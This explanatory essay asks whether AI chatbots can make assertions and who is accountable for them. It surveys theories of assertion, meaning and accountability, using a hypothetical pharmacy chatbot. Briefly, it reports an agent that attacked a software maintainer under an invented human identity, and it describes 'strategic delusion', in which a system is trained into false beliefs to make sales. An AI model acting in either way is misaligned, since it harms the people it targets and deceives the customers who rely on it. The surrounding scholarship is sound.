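# Whether an AI system can be accountable for its assertions without settling whether it has a mind

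## What assertion, accountability and mental states are

Accountability for what AI systems say is a subject in the philosophy of language, ethics and law. Chatbots produce sentences that look like statements of fact, and people rely on them, but some are false. The central dispute is whether people can check, challenge and correct such statements, and make somebody answer for them, without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

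Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on its website. A software firm built the chatbot on a language model that another company trained. A customer names a blood thinner and an anti-inflammatory painkiller and asks whether it is safe to take them together. The reply reads, "Yes, you can safely take these together." But the combination can cause serious bleeding. The customer takes both and ends up in hospital.

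In a case like this, whether a person or company can be held to account for the sentence is a separate question from whether the chatbot itself can be, though people often merge the two. The pharmacy may well have to answer for the sentence even if the chatbot can no more be held to account than a till can. And showing that the chatbot had made a genuine claim of its own would not by itself relieve the pharmacy of responsibility.

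The sentence came from a large language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The model can then continue text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question about two medicines might be an answer, another question, or an anecdote from a health forum. In fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on more selective material, such as example answers written by people and people's ratings of the system's own outputs. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024), a philosophical paper on whether chatbots can assert anything, adopts a point from the philosophers Patrick Butlin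 and Emanuel Viebahn. The outputs of a merely pre-trained model may have no function beyond being statistically likely, whereas the right sort of fine-tuning may give them the function of being true or informative. This claim about function requires no assumption about what the model believes. Having that function doesn't make the sentences true, since a rater can reward an answer that merely sounds right.

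### Claims, questions and stories

Philosophers use the term "speech acts" for things people do in saying something, such as stating, asking, ordering and promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force. "You are taking both medicines", "Are you taking both medicines?" and "Take both medicines" have the same content, that the customer takes both, but they differ in force because a speaker would normally use the first to state, the second to ask and the third to order. An assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true. A person can utter a true sentence without asserting anything, as when someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining" and it happens to be raining outside.

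Statements and orders differ partly in where the mistake lies when the words don't match the world. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. Assertions are like the detective's list, which is why the pharmacy chatbot's sentence counts as wrong and not just unhelpful. Guesses are too, so something else must distinguish assertions from guesses. One common test is the reply "How do you know?", which is fair after an assertion but odd after a guess.

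Fiction is harder to separate from assertion, because a novelist writes ordinary declarative sentences. Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) compares a news report in the *New York Times* with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. The reporter is subject to four rules: she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, she must be able to supply evidence for it, it must not already be obvious to everyone concerned, and she commits herself to believing it. None of these rules applies to Murdoch, who on Searle's view pretends to assert, without meaning to deceive anyone. Since nobody can pretend without intending to, he concludes that the author's intentions make a text fiction, and that no feature of the wording does. *The force of fictional discourse* (Bergman and Franzén 2022) sets out the main rival view, on which a storyteller prescribes that readers make-believe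 what the text says, and rejects both that view and Searle's.

Searle's test is awkward for chatbots. People easily tell a chatbot's stories from its statements. As Williams and Bayne observe, people worry about falsehoods that a system presents as fact, but mostly not about falsehoods that follow the request "Write a short fictional story about..." If the system has no intentions, its intentions can't explain this difference. The request and the setting seem to explain it instead, and a pharmacy's help window is not a setting for stories. This shows how people take the chatbot's sentence, but it doesn't yet show that the sentence is an assertion.

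### Four accounts of assertion and what they require of a mind

Whether an AI system's output is an assertion depends on what an assertion is, and different accounts require different mental states. A belief is a state of taking something to be so. An intention is a state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. Conscious experience is harder to define, but is usually explained by saying that there is something it is like to have it, as there is with pain. These states can occur separately. A pharmacist in dreamless sleep still believes that aspirin thins the blood, and a newborn can be in pain without intending anyone to believe anything. So a theory may require one of these states but not the others, and saying that a system "has no mind" leaves open which of them it lacks.

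On the oldest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief. Lying is a problem for this account, because a pharmacist who calls a drug combination safe while believing it dangerous has still asserted that it is safe. The account therefore can't require the speaker to hold the belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish repair it by requiring instead that the speaker intend the hearer to take the words as a reason to think the speaker has the belief. Max Black and Donald Davidson say that the speaker represents herself as believing what she says. That would explain why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd although it might be true. But nobody has made very clear what representing oneself as believing something involves, since an actor on a stage also does it in some sense. If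 it depends only on how people conventionally understand declarative sentences, a chatbot with no beliefs might do it. Williams and Bayne find a stricter requirement plausible, that a speaker must at least have the capacity to believe or disbelieve what it says.

A more demanding account comes from Paul Grice. His 1957 article "Meaning" was about what it is for a speaker to mean something, and later writers turned it into a definition of assertion. A pharmacist asserts to a customer that the medicines are safe together if and only if

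1. she intends her words to produce in the customer the belief that they are safe;
2. she intends the customer to recognise that intention;
3. she intends the customer to believe it at least partly because she has that intention.

The last condition excludes a pharmacist who silently hands over a printed safety table and relies on it to convince the customer. The account requires intentions about another person's mental states but doesn't mention conscious experience. Most current chatbots would struggle to qualify, on the usual understanding of what such intentions involve, but the account faced objections before anyone applied it to machines. Peter Strawson pointed out that a speaker can satisfy all three conditions while hiding one of the intentions from the hearer, and that adding a fourth condition to prevent this only allows the same deception one level up. Searle objected that speakers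 need only aim to be understood. For example, a witness who repeats a denial for the tenth time, with no hope of persuading anybody, is still asserting it.

Timothy Williamson took a different approach in the 1990s, arguing that a rule defines assertion much as rules define chess. His rule is "One must: assert p only if one knows p". Rival accounts replace knowledge with truth, belief or justification. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, provided the rule applies to her, so lies count as assertions. The choice of rule affects whether a speaker needs a mind to keep it. On the standard view, knowledge requires belief, so only a believer could keep Williamson's rule. Keeping the truth rule depends only on whether what the speaker says is true. The justification rule is somewhere in between. Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a teacher who is a convinced creationist but tells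 her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence favours it. Lackey thinks Stella's assertion is proper, and if so, proper assertion doesn't require belief.

Researchers have tested experimentally whether assertion requires truth or only justification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later results reversed the early ones. In John Turri's 2013 study, most participants said that a woman should not tell a guest she owned a 1990 Rolex when her inventory listed one by mistake. This seemed to support a rule that requires truth. Later studies asked whether a speaker in such a position was permitted to make the claim, or whether it was appropriate, and most participants then accepted well-founded claims that happened to be false. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which Turri's participants had apparently read as a question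 about what would serve the woman's aims. The evidence currently favors the justification rule. This helps somewhat in assessing claims without assessing beliefs, because a third party can often inspect the grounds for a claim.

Even so, a rule can define a speaker's act only if it is in force for that speaker, which may depend on the speaker's mental states. Some philosophers think the speaker must understand the rule or intentionally accept it. Butlin and Viebahn hold instead that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, which may require consciousness, or at least caring about something.

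On the remaining account, to assert is to take on a commitment. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract that exposes the signer to penalties if the statement turns out false. Marsili argues in *The definition of assertion* that philosophers have grouped two things under "commitment". One, which Marsili calls "accountability" in a narrow sense, is that if the claim is false, other people may, but need not, criticise the speaker or trust her less. The other, "discursive responsibility", is that if someone legitimately questions the claim, the speaker must show that it is true or take it back. Speakers commonly meet such a challenge by pointing to whoever they got the claim from.

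A speaker can be open to criticism for saying something false without having to defend it when challenged, and the reverse is also possible. Marsili imagines a dinner at which someone says "I bet that they are in bed together" about two absent colleagues, knowing that one was never invited and the other is doing paperwork. Because the speaker presents this as a guess, the others can't reasonably ask "How do you know?", but they may fairly criticise the speaker when the truth comes out. In a debating competition, a speaker has to defend the motion against every challenge, but nobody may reproach her if it is false.

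Marsili thinks commitment alone is not enough for assertion. Peter Pagin had objected that a person can say "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" without claiming that Socrates never existed. Marsili's full definition therefore requires the speaker to utter words with a certain content, thereby present that content as true, and thereby undertake the double commitment to it. Requiring words with that content also excludes hints. If the chatbot had replied only "Take the painkiller with food", it would have suggested that the combination was safe without stating it.

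Of the four accounts, this one seems the most compatible with a speaker that has no mind, since both parts of the commitment concern what other people may do and expect. (Robert Brandom, its best-known defender, adds that an assertion also licenses hearers to repeat the claim.) However, this depends on how "undertakes" is understood. William Alston says the speaker takes on the liability "knowingly", which requires a mental state. Marsili takes no side, noting that some theorists accept unintentional assertions and that anyone who doesn't can add a clause requiring the speaker to commit herself knowingly and intentionally. Whether a mindless system can assert depends largely on whether that clause should be added.

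### Accountability and its neighbours

Scholars of government use "accountability" more broadly than Marsili does, for a whole relation between parties. In the standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to bad publicity. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though not that anyone impose them, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from just providing information. If the pharmacy published all its chatbot's conversations, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if somebody in particular could question it about them and act on the answers.

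This definition does not mention belief or experience, and it allows organisations to be actors. Bovens writes in his explanation that the actor must "feel obliged" to come forward, but the summary list requires only that the actor "is obliged". The list is surely the better guide, because few people think an audit office or a pharmacy chain literally feels anything.

Two papers consider whether software can be the actor in Bovens's accountability relation. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want to build programs that take part in account-giving, which they divide into phases of information, debate and judgement. In their hypothetical earthquake scenario, a human operator asks a delivery robot why it arrived late, questions its answers, and changes the rule that had kept it from requesting a new aerial survey. This exchange has the structure of Bovens's relation,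 though the robot suffers nothing. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think AI systems can't fill the actor's role, since nobody can sue or punish them and they feel no remorse.

Several other notions are closely related to accountability, and arguments about AI go wrong when they confuse them. Causal responsibility is the least demanding. Cranefield and Oren repeat Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty, so that two strangers meet and eventually marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody will call the passenger to account for it. Similarly, the chatbot's sentence helped to cause the bleeding, whatever else is true of the chatbot.

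Answerability, one part of accountability, is the obligation to give reasons when asked. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates it from blameworthiness, which is being a fitting target of resentment or indignation. The paper argues that a person who puts an AI agent to work can owe others an explanation for the harm it does without having been at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If this is right, the pharmacy owes the customer an explanation even if it tested the chatbot very carefully. Liability is a matter of legal rules that attach penalties or payments to conduct. It can exist without answerability, as when an insurer settles the customer's claim and nobody explains what happened.

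Accountability for a claim has five parts if we combine what theorists of assertion say about claims with what Bovens says about conduct. Different parties may supply these parts, so a system might contribute to some while a company supplies the rest.

1. People can judge the claim correct or incorrect. A pharmacist can look up the two medicines and find that the chatbot's answer was false, and needs no opinion about the chatbot's beliefs to do it. This goes better with a flat "yes" than with "most people should be fine".

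2. People can trace the claim to a source. A saved transcript and the pharmacy's name on the page will usually be enough. It isn't always so easy. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, publicly attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent operated under an invented human identity, its operator remained unidentifiable, and the trail ended at the program.

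3. People can demand reasons. The customer can type "How do you know?" and will get some text back, and whether that text gives the real grounds for the earlier answer is a further matter. The customer can also put the question to the pharmacy, which might point to the drug database that the chatbot was supposed to draw on.

4. Someone can withdraw the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a person can apologise for a punch but can't take it back, whereas people do take back claims, and after that they no longer have to defend them. A corrected message from the chatbot might count as a withdrawal, or it might take a notice from the pharmacy. Neither helps a customer who has already swallowed the tablets.

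5. Consequences can follow. Customers may stop trusting the chatbot, a regulator may order the pharmacy to switch it off, and a court may award damages. The pharmacy can lose money and custom over the sentence; whether anything that happens to the chatbot is a consequence *for* the chatbot is much less clear.

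## The argument that claims can be answered for without a theory of mind

None of the five parts of accountability for a claim obviously requires an opinion about what the claim's source believes, intends or feels. This suggests an argument that people can hold someone to account for a chatbot's claims while philosophers still disagree about whether chatbots have minds. Different writers defend different parts of the argument, which runs as follows.

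1. The output has a public meaning, which competent readers of the language can work out.
2. Whether the output is correct depends on the world and not on the speaker's mind.
3. Challenge, defence and retraction are public performances.
4. People can attach consequences to someone or something without knowing anything about the system's inner life.

Therefore accountability for the claim doesn't have to wait for a theory of mind, in the sense of a theory about which things have mental states. (Psychologists use the same phrase for the ability to work out what other people are thinking, which is a different matter.)

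The pharmacy chatbot's reply, "Yes, you can safely take these together", seems to fit all four premises. Anyone who reads English and has seen the customer's question knows what the reply means. It is false because of what the two medicines do in the body, and it would be just as false coming from a sincere pharmacist or a liar. If the customer's daughter types "Are you sure?", she can assess the response on the screen, as she could a correction from the pharmacy. A court can order the pharmacy to pay damages, and the software firm can switch the chatbot off, without either forming a view on machine consciousness.

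Premise 2 doesn't cover every sentence. "I believe these are safe" is about the speaker's mental state, so its truth depends on the speaker's mind. But the claims people rely on are mostly about other things. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes looking up the actor David Alan Grier. Google's AI summary described an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport checked and found that an actor and a professor share the name. He didn't need a view about the system's mental states to discover the mistake.

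Rapaport's essay is about the Turing Test, in which a judge converses with a machine and decides, from its replies alone, whether it could pass for a person. He concludes that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, and that taking outputs at face value raises the same social and moral problems whether or not the system passes. In his view, anyone who accepts a search summary without checking it is acting as a credulous judge, and he urges people to be incredulous instead. This supports the idea that people can check a system's claims without a theory of mind. But his advice is for readers, and it leaves open who should be held accountable when a reader trusts an output and is harmed.

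### Somebody is accountable, or the system is

The words "someone or something" in premise 4 allow two conclusions. The weak one is that somebody, such as the pharmacy, can be accountable for the claim, and the strong one is that the system itself can be. For the weak conclusion, it is enough that the pharmacy defends or withdraws the sentence and bears the consequences. The strong conclusion requires a stronger reading of the same premises, in which any defence or retraction is the system's own act and the consequences are consequences for the system.

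The weak conclusion is only that not knowing whether an AI system has a mind doesn't prevent accountability for its claims. There may still be no one who can be held accountable, as with the OpenClaw agent, whose operator is unidentified.

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, supports the weak conclusion on practical grounds. It argues that when a law says an AI "decides" or "recognises" something, the wording hides the people who chose the data, the thresholds and how the result is used. It recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", with "decide" kept for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. A buyer who states the image conditions, performance threshold and tolerated error, instead of asking for a system that can "see an apple", has set a requirement that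 a test can show to be unmet. Likewise, instead of "AI verifies identity", legislators can write that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, trained by a particular developer on specified data, under defined thresholds.

In the pharmacy's case, that would mean replacing "the chatbot thought the combination was safe" with a description of who deployed which model, what drug data it drew on, and how often it answered interaction questions wrongly in testing. This is clearly better, but it still depends on meaning, because nobody can count wrong answers without reading them as sentences that are true or false. If officials went further and wrote only that the system "generated text", they would leave out what the customer is complaining about. Brookings also says flatly that these systems have no intent or understanding, but its drafting advice would be just as good if that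 were wrong.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* argues for the weak conclusion on philosophical grounds. Leighton holds that there is no single answer to whether language models really speak, because each theory of meaning sets different conditions for speech. Followers of Grice require intentions about the hearer's mental states. Causal theorists require links between words and the things they stand for, and others require representations whose function, usually acquired through evolution, is to track something. Pragmatists look at the part a sentence plays in a social practice. Yet these theorists largely agree that people who use chatbots draw inferences from the outputs, challenge them, and get revised versions back. Leighton proposes starting from this agreement and adding a richer condition only when a particular purpose requires it.

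On this minimal account, a sentence is a claim about the world because people are entitled to treat it as one, and Leighton sets three conditions for that entitlement. People must be able to challenge the claim and ask for reasons. The entitlement must lapse if the claim turns out to be false. And observations, instrument readings and failed actions must count as grounds for withdrawing the claim. Statements about drug interactions easily meet these conditions, since pharmacists look them up and doctors see the patients who bleed. The conditions apply to the practice around the sentence, so the chatbot doesn't have to satisfy them alone.

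But Leighton rejects the strong conclusion, that the system itself can be accountable. A "norm-sensitive" system adjusts its output to fit the rules, as when a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the model apologises and corrects itself. A "norm-responsible" agent recognises the rules as binding on it and treats its claims as its own. Leighton thinks current models are only norm-sensitive, so the commitments belong to the developers, deployers and users. The argument for excluding the models is that they lack any self-conscious relation to what they produce, which is a claim about their mental states. The argument for holding people to account doesn't depend on a theory of mind, so somebody who wants to stay neutral about minds can accept that weak conclusion but has to leave the strong one open.

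### Cappelen and Dever's wider concept of assertion

Hardly anyone defends the strong conclusion in full. Cranefield and Oren come close in engineering, with their account-giving programs. Among philosophers, Cappelen and Dever (2021) come closest, in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what makes that number an assessment of Lucie, and whether the system can commit itself to that content as well as have it.

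Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of meaning are broadly right but too closely modelled on people. They propose "anthropocentric abstraction", which means taking a theory that works for humans, finding the part that only humans could satisfy, and replacing it with something more general. They try this on predication, which distinguishes saying that Lucie is high risk from merely mentioning Lucie and high risk. In humans, they suggest, a mental act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. Evolution can give a human or animal state its function, but a program might get one from its designers. If so, the credit-scoring program SmartCredit could predicate high risk of Lucie without anything like a human mental act. Where several abstractions are possible, they would choose the one that lets the people interpreting the system gain the most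 knowledge.

Predicating something is not enough to assert it, at least if people can imagine something as red without committing themselves to its being red. Cappelen and Dever list the main theories of assertion and predict that each will turn out to be "parochial", and that abstraction will produce a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems. They don't carry out this project. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category, and Dever is sympathetic to the view that predication already involves commitment. Williams and Bayne think the project is unlikely to succeed, because someone would have to construct the more abstract theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones by standards both sides accept.

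The hardest part would be deciding which features of human assertion are only human peculiarities. Having a voice surely is one. Having something to lose when a claim turns out false might be another, or it might be what makes a commitment worth anything. Choosing the theory that gives hearers the most knowledge is unlikely to settle this, because that standard measures what hearers gain and has little bearing on what a speaker owes them. Even a successful abstraction would show only that SmartCredit asserts things. It would take a further argument to show that Lucie could hold SmartCredit to account, and not just the bank.

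### Whether text without intentions means anything

All of this assumes premise 1, that the output means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning. If they are right, premise 2 fails too, because the pharmacy chatbot's reply had no meaning and so was neither true nor false.

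Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. It could only be false if "bat" meant the animal, so her intention must have fixed the meaning even though her hearers had good reason to interpret her differently. Intentions also seem to fill in what vaguer words leave out. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

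Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all sentences have such gaps, even those that seem to have none, because marks on a page mean something only under a set of conventions, and the same marks could fall under many. "There is something in the boot" may be about the back of a car in British English, but is about footwear in Canadian English. They hold that only the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply.

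They argue that models lack the required intentions, partly because a model trained purely on text has no information about the things that words stand for, and partly because of how models are trained and process information. The first point is less persuasive now that, as Williams and Bayne note, most leading systems also process images and sound. The blogger anotherpanacea makes a fair objection to the second kind of argument in *Denotation Without Answerability*, pointing out that no part of a description of firing neurons contains an intention either, yet people have intentions. This shows that a description of the mechanism can't settle the question alone, though it doesn't show that models have intentions.

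The claim that meaning requires intention is also weaker than the examples suggest. In Sita's case, an intention conflicts with the context, and the intention determines the meaning. It doesn't follow that context decides nothing when there is no intention to conflict with it. In the pharmacy's case, the customer's question makes clear which two medicines "these" refers to and what kind of safety is at issue. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they set aside outputs that are "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. They also accept that a speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" for the back of a car if she has no reason to expect her audience to understand. If the audience's situation limits meaning that much, an intention has little left to settle in the pharmacy exchange.

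### Borrowed meaning

Externalists about meaning reply more directly that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as their surroundings and how the rest of the community uses the word. Cappelen and Dever compare this with the value of a banknote, which nobody could discover by studying the threads in the paper. On this view, it is a similar mistake to look for the meaning of a network's output in its internal numbers.

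In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch makes this argument for names, using Saul Kripke's theory of reference. Someone introduces a name for a thing, other people pick it up, and each new user joins the chain by intending to use the name for the same thing as before. That is how somebody who has never seen a molecule of warfarin can talk about warfarin. A language model presumably forms no such intention. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a later reply to a critic, Koch explains why he thinks this doesn't matter. People are free to start using a name differently, so they need intentions to keep their use consistent. A model has no such freedom, because its makers built it to keep using words as they are used in its training data, so its design does what intention does in people.

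Not everyone accepts that design can do this. One idea, which Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, traces to the philosopher David Kaplan, is that a chain of use continues only if each repetition is intentional, so a machine copying a word would break it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that a model's words belong to human communication chains, but concludes that the model's outputs can still have meaning and truth-value because of its designers' intentions. This would preserve premise 1 even if meaning requires intentions, since they needn't be the system's.

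Distributional theories of meaning are another alternative to Grice, alongside externalism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without any grasp of meaning, and observes that this charge assumes a Gricean, referential idea of meaning. On a distributional theory, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which language models learn. The theory therefore requires very little for the outputs to have meaning, perhaps too little for this argument. The customer needs the word "safely" to be connected to bleeding itself, and relations among words don't obviously provide that connection.

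### Uttering words as words

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks there is a shorter argument for premise 1. He distinguishes linguistic meaning, which is what words conventionally mean in a community, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate. Text can have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning. So it is a fallacy to infer that a text has no meaning because the machine had no communicative intention, and he finds this fallacy in the original stochastic-parrots paper.

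Green argues that model outputs have linguistic meaning by using J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. If Green uttered the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, he would still have produced a Swahili sentence meaning that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Grammar plays a large part in producing a language model's output, so Green concludes that models perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. He leaves open whether models can also assert anything.

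Koch objects that Green makes phatic acts too easy to perform. Austin described them as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention to speak the language. Someone whose cough happens to sound exactly like "go" hasn't said "go", however well she knows English grammar. This may well be the right reading of Austin, but it fits poorly with Koch's own view that a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference. If it can, it is hard to see why it can't also replace the intention to speak English. The cough also isn't parallel to a chatbot's sentence, because the English word "go" played no part in causing the cough, whereas a vast amount of English writing helped to cause the sentence.

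Premise 1 therefore looks more likely true than false, if it means that the output has its ordinary linguistic meaning. The weak conclusion could hold even without it. Suppose a printer fault turns "Take 1 tablet" into "Take 11 tablets" on a medicine label. Nobody intended the second digit, but the pharmacy could not excuse itself by saying that the label was strictly meaningless, because patients would predictably read it as an instruction to take eleven. A reading that the pharmacy should have foreseen is probably enough to hold it to account. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes a similarly modest assumption in its account of how AI outputs affect a community's language. It stays neutral on whether outputs have content of their own and requires only that people take them up as meaningful. The strong conclusion needs more, because a system can hardly be answerable for a claim that exists only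 in its readers' interpretation.

### Meaning as make-believe

Mallory accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and tries to explain why people can still learn from them. According to Mallory, nearly every major theory of meaning gives reason to deny that the outputs mean anything. Chatbots lack the right causal links to things, have no communicative intentions, and don't follow conventions, which on one influential view requires being able to do otherwise. Yet a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory proposes that the outputs are "fictionally meaningful". Users play a game of make-believe in which a character speaks to them.

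The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what players are to imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and a string of text can likewise serve as a character's statement although nobody meant it. Some games are played for the story, but others are played to convey facts about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the hearer imagines Italy as a boot and so learns where Crotone is.

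Mallory offers this as a kinder explanation of users' behaviour than mass delusion. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist called DOCTOR by turning users' remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took such reactions as a sign of delusional thinking. But if she had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and would rather not have a colleague watching. People treat pocket calculators in the same way. Nobody intends the particular marks that appear on the display, but people have to treat them as numerals to use them.

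On this account, the pharmacy's customer imagines that a pharmacist has said yes, and so comes to believe, literally, that the medicines are safe together. The pharmacy couldn't escape blame as a novelist does, by saying it was all fiction, because a claim made within a game of this kind can still be wrong about the world. Someone who places Crotone on the toe of the boot is wrong about Italy, even though the boot is imaginary. Premise 2 therefore still holds, and the pharmacy can be accountable for supplying a misleading prop. The strong conclusion fails, because outside the game there is no character to question or punish.

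Some users believe they are talking to a person, and Mallory accepts that they are mistaken. Williams and Bayne object that if all chatbot speech is make-believe, an advanced chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop. Mallory does say that modern characters are no more real than older ones in any "metaphysically robust sense". Williams and Bayne think a system built on a language model is closer to being a speaker in such a sense, because it can defend, explain and retract a claim. They call chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning that they are partway to assertion. They also see a problem with Mallory's comparison with scientific models, because if every scientific model is a fiction in the same sense, calling chatbots fictional speakers no longer clearly distinguishes them from literal speakers.

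The objection doesn't undermine the weak conclusion, because even if a chatbot is like a calculator, a shop that sells calculators that add wrongly has to answer for them. But the difference between the two machines is crucial to the strong conclusion, and Williams and Bayne are right that make-believe can't explain it away. A user can pretend that a calculator defends its sums, but only the chatbot produces a defence that the user can examine and find inadequate.

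## Checking what a system says and attributing beliefs to it

The second premise of the argument is that whether an output is correct depends on the world and not on the speaker's mind. This is hard to deny for a sentence about two medicines. But people who find that one of a chatbot's sentences was false also want to know whether to trust the next one, and many researchers have approached that question by trying to measure what AI systems believe.

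### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two things that people usually expect together from a good witness. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. An evaluator checks truthfulness by comparing statements with the facts, and honesty by comparing statements with beliefs. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all true. For every statement S:

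- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Under these definitions, an honest system with no false beliefs is truthful, but one with some false beliefs may not be. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, so the definitions are useful only if the system is also required to answer questions.

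Evans and colleagues also think that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist teacher, is a reason to doubt this, because Stella tells her class truths about evolution that she doesn't believe. A chatbot that reproduces entries from a good drug database might be similar, since its beliefs, if it has any, might play no part in what it says.

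Evans and colleagues recommend that rules for AI aim at truthfulness, partly because there is no agreed way to ascribe beliefs to these systems. A developer could escape an honesty rule by building a system so hard to interpret that the word "belief" barely applied to it. A set of connected programs might also produce a falsehood although no identifiable part of it stated something that it didn't believe. The paper compares this to a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. A truthfulness rule would still apply to the falsehood, even if no program could be shown to have broken an honesty rule.

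The most interesting reason Evans and colleagues give is that incentives can change what a system believes. Suppose a developer rewards a system for telling customers that a product is safe, and penalises it for stating anything it doesn't believe. The system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that the product is safe, even if it isn't, so its honesty wouldn't protect the customer. They call this "strategic delusion". It could arise by accident in training, or a developer could produce it deliberately, perhaps by changing the system's beliefs only while it makes a sale.

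No system will state only truths, and evaluators don't know all the truths, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The evaluator considers what information the system had, what contemporary systems can understand, and how strict the field's standards of evidence are. It doesn't matter why the system made the statement. The pharmacy chatbot's "yes" would easily fail this standard, because ordinary reference works warn against combining blood thinners with anti-inflammatory painkillers. A wrong answer about an interaction that nobody had yet discovered would pass.

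An evaluator can apply the phrase "could have recognised" to a system without attributing beliefs to it, by asking whether comparable systems usually get the answer right when given the same information. The standard can also become stricter over time, so that a mistake that was excusable in a system from 2021 is negligent in one from 2026.

This standard is deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover true statements that mislead, such as "Many people take these two medicines", and it rarely requires a system to volunteer information. Replies that contain no falsehood could still seriously harm a customer. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system already known to be truthful whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading.

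### Scoring answers

Anyone can check a single claim about a medicine by looking it up. But to judge a system, testers need a score that covers many claims, and a badly chosen score will encourage developers to build the wrong thing.

Accuracy, the proportion of questions that the system answers correctly, is the simplest measure. If testers count nothing else, a system that guesses will do at least as well as one that admits ignorance, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Testers can correct this by also counting abstentions, in which the system declines to answer. One scheme awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A system with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above one half. That threshold is much too low for advice about medicines. If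 a wrong answer loses k points, answering is better than abstaining only when p is above k/(k + 1), so a tester who wants the system to abstain below 90% needs a penalty of 9 points.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities that a system states and how often its claims turn out true. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts, which testers now use for many kinds of claims. It is the mean of the squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

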